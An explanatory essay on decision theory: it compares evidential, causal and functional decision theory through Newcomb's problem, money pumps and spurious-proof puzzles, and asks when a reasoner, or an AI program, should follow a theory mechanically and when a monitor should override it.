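# Following a Decision Theory Mechanically or Overriding It by Judgement

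## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and what counts as an override

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, especially under uncertainty. A decision theory, as the term is used here, is a rule that determines which of the available acts are permissible, given a reasoner's beliefs and values. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which agree about nearly all ordinary choices but disagree about a few strange ones. Each of the best-known rules gives advice that strikes many people as foolish in at least one case. Anyone who accepts one of these rules must therefore decide whether to follow it every time or remain free to set it aside when its advice looks bad.

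### Decision problems and expected utility

A decision problem has three parts. The acts are the things the reasoner can do. The states are the ways the world might be that bear on the result, listed so that exactly one of them obtains. Each pairing of an act with a state yields an outcome. The reasoner supplies a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much she values it, and a probability for each state. The expected utility of an act is then the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

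EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂) × U(A and S₂) + …

Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat is worth 200 to her, a year on an unsound one 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of sailing is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so she should sail. The calculation takes her numbers as given and doesn't determine whether anyone ought to value a year on a sound boat at 200.

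Such a table can mislead when the acts affect how likely the states are, and the main theories differ over how to avoid this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her two states. If she will pass, having fun is worth 5 to her and studying is worth 1. If she will fail, having fun is worth −2 and studying is worth −8. Having fun is better in both states (it *dominates* studying), so she doesn't study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass. If she is 90% confident of passing when she studies and 20% confident when she doesn't, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. To avoid the mistake, either the states have to be independent of the acts, or their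 probabilities have to vary with the acts.

### Three theories

Two events can be independent in the sense that neither is evidence for the other, or in the sense that neither causes the other. Acts usually make events more likely by causing them, but one event can also be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next one will too, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

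Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, supposing one learns that one has performed it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) describe the two in terms that make both rules sound reasonable. Under EDT, one picks the act that comes with the best spread of outcomes. Under CDT, one picks the act that comes with the best spread when everything outside one's control is held fixed.

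Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the reasoner choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare a person who decides by a certain procedure, and a predictor with an accurate model of that procedure, to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one calculator shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will show the same, though neither affects the other.

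All three theories maximise expected utility. They differ only in which probability goes into the sum:

- EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S given A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S given *do* A) × U(A and S)
- FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S given *do* "my procedure outputs A") × U(A and S)

The word *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an imagined intervention in which we set one thing, let the change affect whatever depends on it, and leave everything else alone. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws the same contrast with diagrams. EDT conditions on the act, so the act can be evidence about the reasoner and about anyone who has studied her. CDT intervenes on the act, so the act no longer depends on its usual causes. FDT intervenes further back, on the rule that produces the act. FDT is the least finished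 of the three because nobody has a general method for determining which events depend on a procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that separates EDT from CDT, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The reasoner may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would two-box. Nozick assumes only that the reasoner has enormous confidence in the predictor, while Yudkowsky and Soares specify a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

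| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. On the evidential reckoning, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the box is full and two-boxing makes it 1% likely:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

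EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, because the prediction has already been made and the reasoner's choice can't change it. Let p be her credence (her degree of belief) that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. FDT gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. The prediction was based on a model of the reasoner's procedure, so when she imagines the procedure giving a different output, she must also imagine a different prediction.

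Each camp accuses the other of something like the student's blunder. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle objected that the argument for two-boxing assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not here. Two-boxers reply that causal independence is what matters. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives them a good argument. Suppose a trusted friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave you richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You already know what she will advise, so you have no reason to wait for her signal. One-boxers point out that they tend to end up richer, but whether this shows a fault in two-boxing has long been disputed. No consensus has emerged. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0%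 favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two more cases. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has filled the second only if it foresaw that the reasoner would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. She sees that both are full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, because she can already see the money and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because it considers how the output of her decision procedure affects the prediction and ignores, in that calculation, what she has already seen. In the second case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT and FDT recommend smoking because she would enjoy it. EDT in its standard form recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

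| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent and full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | smoke |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | abstain |
| FDT | one box | one box | smoke |

It is easy to stick to one of these theories with Nozick's original amounts. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) change the amount in the transparent box. Someone with absolute confidence in the dominance argument would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar. Someone with absolute confidence in the evidential calculation would leave the transparent box even if it held close to a million. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT recommends leaving it as long as it holds less than $980,000. Someone who follows EDT would therefore leave a visible $979,000 for an advantage of $1,000 in expected value. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that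 nobody has such confidence in a single procedure, and that it would be irrational to have it. Even someone who rejects that conclusion may find these choices uncomfortable.

### Mechanical application, monitors and overrides

Each of the formulas above can be read as a statement of what makes a choice rational or as a set of instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that one could read the EDT equation as an algorithm for a person to follow "scrupulously" or for a programmer to build into a machine. The algorithm takes the beliefs and observations, computes a number for each act, and performs the act with the highest number. *Decision Theories*, a primer for newcomers, defines a decision theory as an algorithm and gives the simple example of a chess program, which takes in a position, computes a move, and plays it.

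*Mechanical application* means doing whatever the theory recommends, with no other process that can block the act. A *monitor* is a process outside the theory that inspects its recommendations and can block or replace them. It might be a second rule, another person, or the reasoner's own sense that something has gone wrong. An *override* occurs when the reasoner declines to follow the recommendation without changing the theory's inputs or its rule.

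Under these definitions, whether someone applies a theory mechanically depends on how they are set up to reason, so a record of always following the theory doesn't establish it. Someone who has followed expected utility in ten thousand consecutive choices, but would have balked at outrageous advice, has a monitor and so isn't applying the theory mechanically, even if they have never needed to override it. A theory can also permit more than one act, so choosing on a whim between two acts that tie for first place doesn't override the theory.

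### Five ways to end up in the taxi

People set a theory's advice aside, or seem to, for different reasons, and only one of those reasons makes it an override. This is easiest to see in an ordinary choice, because nobody is predicting what the agent will do and CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice.

A traveller can reach the airport by train or by taxi. She values catching her flight at 100 and missing it at 0, and the taxi costs her an extra 10 whether or not she catches the flight. She thinks she has a 0.95 probability of arriving in time by train and 0.99 by taxi. The expected value of the train is therefore 0.95 × 100 = 95, and that of the taxi is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × (−10) = 89. If she applies the theory mechanically, she takes the train. But she feels strongly that she ought to take the taxi, and in each of the following stories she does.

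In the first, she rechecks her numbers. The railway's website mentions engineering works, so she cuts the train's chance to 0.85. Its expected utility drops to 85, and the theory now recommends the taxi. Or she realises that she had misjudged a value. The flight is to her sister's wedding, and missing it would be worth −200 to her, before any fare. The train's expected utility is then 85 and the taxi's is 87. Her unease may well have prompted the check, but she isn't overriding the theory, because she still does what it recommends once the numbers are corrected.

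She might instead find that her description of the problem is incomplete. Catching the flight after an hour of fretting on a slow train is worse for her than catching it calmly, but her table treated the two as the same outcome. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that applies here: if an agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance to the same outcome without it, the outcome is described too coarsely. If the fretting lowers the value of each train outcome by 8, whether or not she makes the flight, the train falls to 87, below the taxi's 89.

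Redescription is the most likely of the five to be a disguised override. Thoma illustrates the danger with a person who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Expected utility theory forbids such circular preferences, but she can always claim to comply by insisting that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different things. If people can change any unwelcome recommendation by adding "and it feels wrong" to the outcome, the theory no longer rules anything out. One remedy Thoma describes, from John Broome, is to hold that caring about some differences is irrational. A simpler test is whether the traveller would stand by the new description in other situations. If an hour of fretting is really as bad for her as losing 8, she should be willing to give up nearly 8 to avoid such an hour next week, when no taxi is in question.

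Then there is the traveller who never does the sum. She is late, she is carrying two suitcases, and she waves down a cab because working out the odds would cost more trouble than it could save. The theory has recommended nothing to her, so she has declined nothing. (If she knows quite well that the answer would be "train" and skips the arithmetic so as not to see it, she has overridden the theory in all but form.)

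A fourth traveller does the calculation and accepts the result, but gives up on expected utility. From now on she will choose whichever act is least likely to lead to the worst outcome, here a missed flight, so she takes the taxi, which has a 1% risk, rather than the train, which has a 5% risk. She has changed her theory, and she may apply the new one just as mechanically. An agent can even replace a theory by following it. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, CDT recommends that an agent who can rewrite herself should stop using CDT for future Newcomb-like problems, since becoming a predictable one-boxer before the prediction is made does cause predictors to fill the box. An agent who rewrites herself for this reason is following CDT when she does so.

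The last traveller changes none of this. She has checked the timetable and stands by 0.95, her values and her description of the outcomes. She still thinks that maximising expected utility is the right rule, and she means to use it again tomorrow. The expected utility is 95 for the train and 89 for the taxi, but she overrides the rule and takes the taxi because taking the train seems to her a mistake.

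An onlooker who sees five women get into five taxis cannot tell their cases apart by conduct alone. A report that someone "went against the theory" is therefore poor evidence of an override until one knows which beliefs and values she was working from. The same is true in Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright favour two-boxing when the reasoner knows that her choice cannot affect the opaque box, but they observe that in practice she might doubt this, since the box sits on a stage, someone is thumping about under the floorboards, and the predictor moonlights as a magician. Suppose she gives credence q to the hypothesis that her choice itself settles whether the million is there. Under CDT, the expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing whenever q is greater than one in a thousand. A self-declared causal decision theorist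 who leaves the $1,000 behind may be overriding her theory, or she may be following it without believing the story as told.

On one view, a reasoner should always do what the correct theory recommends, and should treat a recommendation that really is bad as proof that the theory is wrong and needs replacing. Yudkowsky and Soares lean this way when they grant that a person could beat both CDT and EDT by switching judiciously between them, and count that against both theories. On the opposing view, a decision theory is, in Schmidtz and Wright's words, "something we decide to apply", so a reasoner who used judgement to adopt it may also use judgement to set it aside. The two sides disagree about whether a reasoner who has checked her numbers and her description of the problem, and who still accepts the theory, can have a good reason to act against its advice merely because the advice looks bad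 to her.

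## The argument that an unmonitored theory can be exploited

One reason to keep the power to override a theory concerns what other people could do to someone who lacks it. If she always does what her theory recommends, anyone who can work out the recommendation knows what she will do. If the theory recommends a losing deal in some situation, that person can put her in the situation and collect. The argument has four premises:

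1. The theory's recommendation depends only on the agent's beliefs, her values and the acts open to her.
2. Another party can predict the recommendation.
3. Nothing outside the theory can stop her from performing the recommended act.
4. The other party can bring about a situation in which the recommended act loses, although she could have declined at no cost.

She therefore takes the losing deal. She takes it again whenever the other party offers it, unless her beliefs or values have changed.

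Such an agent is *exploitable*: someone who knows no more than she does about the payoffs can lead her into choices that lose on average or for certain. The definition excludes better-informed opponents because, as Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, losing to one needn't reflect badly on the loser's reasoning. For example, anyone can lose a bet to a person who has already seen the result of the race.

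Except in ties, a formal theory's inputs determine its advice, and an agent who applies the theory mechanically has, by definition, no check that could stop the advised act. It remains open whether others can predict real agents well enough to exploit them, whether serious theories ever recommend exploitative deals, and whether any real agent acts without such a check.

### An offer that CDT always accepts

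*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes, priced at $1 each. A buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. They both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
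| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as fixed. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted he would buy box 1, p₂ his credence that she predicted box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. His credence that box 1 holds money is p₀ + p₂, and his credence that box 2 holds money is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, the sum of these two credences is 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him and costs $1. By CDT, his expected gain from buying it is at least 50 cents, compared with nothing for walking away, so he buys.

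The seller expects to profit, because whichever box he buys holds money only if she guessed wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents and she gains it. EDT and FDT both value the box this way and recommend declining the offer. Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller, since he now knows which box he chose and thinks it is probably empty. He could have foreseen this regret, but CDT gives it no weight when he chooses.

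Experience doesn't help him either. The proof that one box has at least an even chance of holding money works for any credences, as long as he believes that the seller fills the boxes by her rule. CDT still recommends buying again after he has made a hundred purchases and lost about $25.

This makes the case harder for CDT's supporters to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer leaves with less than a one-boxer, but she loses nothing she already had, and her supporters can say that she got as much as she could, given what was already in the boxes. The buyer here can keep his dollar by walking away. The seller also has a reason to set up the case, because she profits from it, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would offer the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

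### How much prediction the seller needs

The seller doesn't need to be 75% accurate, which a defender of CDT might say is impossible. Since the CDT buyer always takes one of the two boxes, she could be right half of the time by guessing at random, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above that is enough if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and uses $2.25 instead of $3. The buyer still thinks that one box has at least an even chance of holding money, so it is worth at least $1.125 to him and he buys. On average he gets 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.90 for his dollar.

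People are predictable to this degree in at least some games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player also wants to make a choice her opponent doesn't expect, but most people fall into patterns. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost. A deterministic computer program is even easier to predict, because a seller who has its source code can run a copy and see what it does.

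The buyer could toss a coin to choose his box. If the seller can't predict the coin, her guess is right only half the time and he comes out ahead. But CDT never gives him a reason to toss it, because the value of choosing at random is an average of the values of the two boxes, which can't exceed the value of the better one. At most he is indifferent, and CDT equally allows him to break the tie alphabetically. The seller can also discourage him from tossing the coin by watching him and emptying both boxes if he does. Tossing then causes a loss, so CDT recommends choosing without the coin.

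One might also object that the seller knows more than the buyer, since she knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them over closed. The seller never looks inside, so she knows exactly what the buyer knows, and she still makes 25 cents a sale.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes another case, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which nobody has to study the victim. Suppose that more than 75% of smokers have a certain lesion and more than 75% of non-smokers lack it. Smoking is worth 1 to someone without the lesion and −1 to someone with it, and not smoking is worth 0 to everyone. An agent who thinks she has a 40% chance of having the lesion values smoking at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 under CDT, so she smokes. Her smoking is evidence that makes her more than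 75% sure she has the lesion. A bookmaker then offers her a bet in which she wins 0.5 if she has it and loses 1.5 if she doesn't. The bet looks favourable at those odds, so she takes it. With the lesion her total is −1 + 0.5, and without it her total is 1 − 1.5, so she loses 0.5 either way. She would have lost nothing if she had neither smoked nor bet. The bookmaker relied on a statistic they both knew and on the rule she follows.

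### Paying to avoid the offer

An average loss is open to dispute, because CDT and EDT disagree about which average to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday, when the buyer knows that he will face the two boxes on Tuesday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents.

Someone who refuses on both days pays nothing, but a CDT buyer accepts on Monday. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that choice as one more event in the world and predicts its result as an outsider would. He expects an average loss of 25 cents, so he prefers to pay 20 cents. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

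Defenders of CDT can justify many cases in which the theory gives different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who would commit to one-boxing before the prediction can justify taking both boxes afterwards, because she can no longer influence the prediction. But the seller made her prediction before Monday's choice, so the buyer can't influence it on either day, and the buyer learns nothing overnight. The only change is that a future choice has become a present one, and CDT treats the two differently.

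The Monday fee also shows the effect of assuming that nothing can stop the buyer from acting on his theory. On Monday he can see that Tuesday's purchase is a bad deal, and he pays the fee because he has no other way to prevent it. He would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. In a variant, the seller makes the Monday offer to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and theory, and she pays 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. If she could forbid the purchase, the couple would keep the 20 cents.

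Such a monitor can't use CDT's own figures, because they make the purchase look profitable. It could keep a record of results, but that would be slow. Each purchase either gains $2 or loses $1, and after ten purchases the buyer still has about a 22% chance of being ahead. A quicker check is to suppose that he has already bought the box, calculate his expected gain on that supposition, and block the purchase if he would do better by walking away. Here the expected gain is −$0.25, so the monitor blocks the purchase. The same check lets a causal decision theorist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because supposing that she has taken them, she still gets $11,000 on average. By CDT's standards, though, it would sometimes block too much. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is evidence of bad health but doesn't cause it, and a check of this kind doesn't distinguish evidence from causes.

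The monitor must also keep refusing when CDT most strongly favours buying. If the buyer reliably refuses, the seller usually predicts this and fills both boxes. At 75% accuracy, the expected value of a purchase under CDT is then at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. If the monitor allows a purchase whenever the expected gain is that high, the seller can again predict that the buyer will buy.

### Trading in a circle

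The best-known exploitation argument, the *money pump*, is older and involves no predictor. Gustafsson illustrates it with a story about a dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is now large enough to matter. She starts with contract A. The dean lets her have C for a $20 bribe, then B for another $20, and then A for another $20. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

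CDT, EDT and FDT all rule out circular preferences. The candidate follows a cruder rule. She takes whichever of two options she prefers and treats each choice as if it were her last, so anyone who knows her preferences can predict what she will choose.

The obvious reply is that a real person would notice the exploitation. Frederic Schick said in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming may refuse the next trade and so stop the pump. Rabinowicz quotes the passage in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000).

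"Noticing" could mean two things here, and only one of them is an override. The candidate might look ahead and apply her preferences to the whole series of trades, reasoning backwards from the end (*backward induction*). If she ever holds B, she will pay to return to A, since she prefers A to B even after the fee. Accepting B therefore amounts to accepting A with less money. She prefers C to that, so once she holds C she will refuse B. Taking C at the start is then safe, and she prefers it to A, so she makes that one trade and stops. She has followed her preferences throughout and only applied them to a better description of her choices, so this is not an override.

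This kind of foresight defeats the dean's scheme, but not every scheme. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that looking ahead stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a modified pump that works on agents who reason backwards, provided that the exploiter persists. That pump had a weakness, because backward induction requires the agent to trust her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), removed this difficulty with a pump in which backward induction recommends, at each step, a choice that ends the game.

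A pump with that property needs only three offers, and the dean can announce all of them in advance. The candidate starts with contract A.

1. She may pay $20 to keep A for good, which ends the matter. Otherwise she goes on.
2. She may exchange A for B, which ends the matter. Otherwise she goes on.
3. She may exchange A for C or keep A, and either choice ends the matter.

If she declines every offer, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A less $20 and B, and she prefers A even after the fee. The dean hides nothing from her and she forgets nothing, but her foresight leads her to pay $20 for a contract she could have kept for free.

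To escape this pump she needs the other kind of noticing. She has to see that she is about to pay for something she could have for free, and refuse, even though correctly applying her preferences at each step would lead her to pay. One way is to plan to decline all three offers and stick to the plan, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks rationality governs single acts rather than whole sequences. He also doubts that being open to a pump is enough to prove a set of preferences irrational. He compares it to violating Reflection, the principle that one's present probabilities should match the ones one expects to hold later, since a persistent bookmaker can set up a Dutch book against people who do that too. Gustafsson thinks that exploitability does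 prove irrationality, and he argues that the resolute escape has problems when spelled out. Both agree that the candidate will be exploited if nothing stops her from following her preferences at each step.

### A rule about options already refused

Money pumps also threaten people whose preferences have gaps. Suppose someone prefers neither of two careers, professor and pianist, to the other, and adding or taking away $20 doesn't give her a preference. She can then permissibly swap the professorship for the pianist's career, and later swap that career for the professorship less $20. She ends up with something strictly worse than she started with, although no single swap went against her preferences.

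The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended a simple rule against taking any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up the professorship, the rule forbids the second swap, which would give her the same professorship less $20. It restricts her very little, because her preferences already permitted her to keep the piano career and the rule only chooses among permitted acts. A monitor that enforced it would need a list of past refusals and would never have to override anything.

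With circular preferences, the same list does override the candidate's preference. Once she has traded contract A for contract C, she prefers B to C, but the rule forbids her to accept B because it is worse than A, which she has turned down. In the pump with three announced offers, the first offer is to keep A for $20. If she declines it, the rule requires her to refuse B at the second offer, because B is worse than keeping A for $20, and to refuse C at the third, because C is worse than B. If she can count on herself to obey the rule, she knows that she will keep A for nothing, so she declines the first offer.

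This monitor's task is easier than that of the monitor protecting the buyer of boxes. It needs a memory and information about future offers, but it can take the agent's preferences as given and doesn't depend on any view about evidence and causation.

Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, point out that exploitation arguments concern an agent's pattern of behaviour, not the steps that produce it. The arguments show that an agent is vulnerable to sure losses if its choices don't fit *any* assignment of probabilities and utilities, but not that it must write such numbers down and maximise. An agent could hold openly imprecise beliefs, use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to work out which whole plans are permissible, pick one of them, and still be immune to sure losses. If that is right, the danger of exploitation is a reason to change something, but it doesn't determine whether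 to repair the theory, bind oneself to a plan or install a monitor.

### Taking five dollars over ten

In the third case, an agent can lose without an opponent. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how a program would choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program's only goal is money, and it knows its own source code and that of its surroundings, which give it whichever bill it picks.

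The program looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the 5, even though taking the 10 would actually get it 10.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

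- Suppose that S has a proof and that the program finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the 5.
- It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, for the empty reason that its condition is false.
- So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this much about itself.
- A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.
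- So S is provable. With enough time the program finds a proof that leads it to take the 5, and it does so.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The program's deduction is sound, but S is useless as advice because it doesn't describe what would happen if the program took the 10. More thought doesn't help, since the act makes S true. The case supports the premise that nothing can block the act, and it doesn't rely on the premise about prediction, because nobody needs to predict the program or make it an offer.

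An opponent could still exploit the flaw. A later part of *Decision Theories* puts a similar reasoner into a tournament in which programs play games against each other with their source code open to inspection. It warns that if a program's code were released beforehand, rivals could write opponents designed to trigger spurious proofs about every move except the one the rivals want. This began as speculation, and readers responded with proofs. One shows that a contrived game can fool even a reasoner whose own deductions contain no errors.

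The easy repairs fail. If the program tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple version, because the genuine proof is very short. But if its surroundings pay out the same amounts in a more roundabout way, the spurious proof may be the shorter one. Making the program uncertain about what it will do doesn't make its expectations sensible either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be broken, so it always turns left. The program could be forced to try each act occasionally and learn from the results, but the results of a one-off act may differ from those of a habit. A security guard who steals once on a random impulse might get away with it, while a guard disposed to steal would never get the job.

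A monitor for this program would have to distinguish a conditional that is informative about the alternatives from one that is true only because the program won't act on it. Watching for the step "I take the 5" in the program's proofs isn't enough, because the program can reach an equivalent statement in another form, and no filter recognises every equivalent form. Under one proposal, the "chicken rule", the program does something as soon as it proves that it won't do it. If its reasoning is consistent, it can then never reach such a proof. The rule still has gaps. In a 2018 discussion with readers, Garrabrant noted that an unsystematic prover might fail to derive "I take 5" but derive "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use the longer sentence to complete the loop.

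An onlooker can easily check the choice, because ten is more than five. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is easy for us because, in describing the problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so we can imagine different agents in the agent's place and compare what they would get. The program has to find that division from inside that world. A monitor outside the program with its own table of payoffs would catch the error at once, at least where such a table exists.

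### Programs, people and the missing check

People take the $10, even though they may give an absurd answer ("I'd have to be blind") when asked what would happen if they took the $5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that we don't yet understand. Yudkowsky (2007) described the same difference between people and programs in *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger threatens an astronomical number of lives unless he is given five dollars. Even a minute chance that he means it dominates the expected utility. A person would laugh and walk on, but Yudkowsky wrote that a silicon chip doesn't look over its code, judge whether it is reasonable and correct it if it isn't. A human servant can think an instruction foolish because the servant exists apart from it, whereas an AI "is its code."

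This is why writers on AI are willing to assume that nothing can stop a program from doing what its decision theory recommends, though the same assumption about people seems far-fetched. A machine that consists only of a decision theory and the means to carry it out has no way to reconsider the recommendation. A programmer can add a check, but the machine won't have one merely because the recommendation would strike us as silly. The check has to come from the machine's design or training.

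A decision rule that resists exploitation is hard to write. Yudkowsky reported that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay Pascal's mugger, and he took this as a sign that his own mind didn't work by the rule he was describing. He couldn't say what standard he was judging the rule's answer by, but he wrote that if he could formalise it, he might have a solution.

Casper's "Achilles heel hypothesis" is that even a system far more capable than people could have a stable flaw in how it makes decisions, one that almost never shows in ordinary use but that an adversary could exploit. CDT's vulnerability to predictors is one of his examples. He supports the hypothesis with a survey of decision theory puzzles, not tests of working systems, and he grants that advanced systems may not consistently follow any single decision theory. The Monday buyer still gives some reason to take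 the hypothesis seriously. He can predict his loss to the cent, but he loses the money anyway because the prediction cannot change what he does on Tuesday.

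## Theories as standards, as procedures and as tools

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale may believe as firmly as before that CDT is the right standard for judging decisions. He is paying to avoid using it as a procedure for making them. People who argue about whether to follow a decision theory often have only one of these roles in mind, and some of their disagreement disappears once they say which.

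### Accepting a standard without reasoning by it

A *standard of right choice* states what makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A *decision procedure* is the series of steps a person follows to reach a choice. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction for ethics in 1971. Critics of act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, had objected that nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything she might do. Bales answered that an account of what makes acts right need not also be a method for finding them. A lifeguard who stops to add up the consequences of a rescue will probably arrive too late, so stopping to calculate is wrong by utilitarianism's own standard.

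CDT can likewise be a standard or a procedure. As a standard, it is the claim that a choice is rational only if no other available act has better expected effects. As a procedure, it is listing the available acts, estimating their effects, calculating their expected values and doing the act that comes out best. A person can meet the standard by habit, by luck or by copying a sensible friend, and sometimes she can meet it only by skipping the procedure. Suppose two roads home differ by at most three minutes, she has no idea which is quicker, and working it out would take her five. CDT permits either road, and if she sets off at once she gets home at least two minutes earlier than if she calculates first.

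A procedure can also have effects because other people respond to it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to how a person decides, so CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer if the person applies it before the predictor makes its prediction. Philosophers call a standard *self-effacing* if it sometimes recommends reasoning by something else. Many think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because calculation takes time and effort and because people react badly to someone who reasons about them that way. Few think this refutes utilitarianism, and a believer in CDT can likewise accept that her theory is self-effacing without giving it up.

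Her opponents find self-effacement harder to accept in a theory of choice, but FDT avoids it only by sometimes recommending a certain loss. When both boxes are transparent and full, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, even though the agent can see that this makes her $1,000 poorer. CDT never recommends that. Reliable predictors make it impossible for a standard both to avoid self-effacement and never to recommend making things worse for certain. One can give up either demand, or conclude that no single standard is correct, much as no voting system has every feature that people want.

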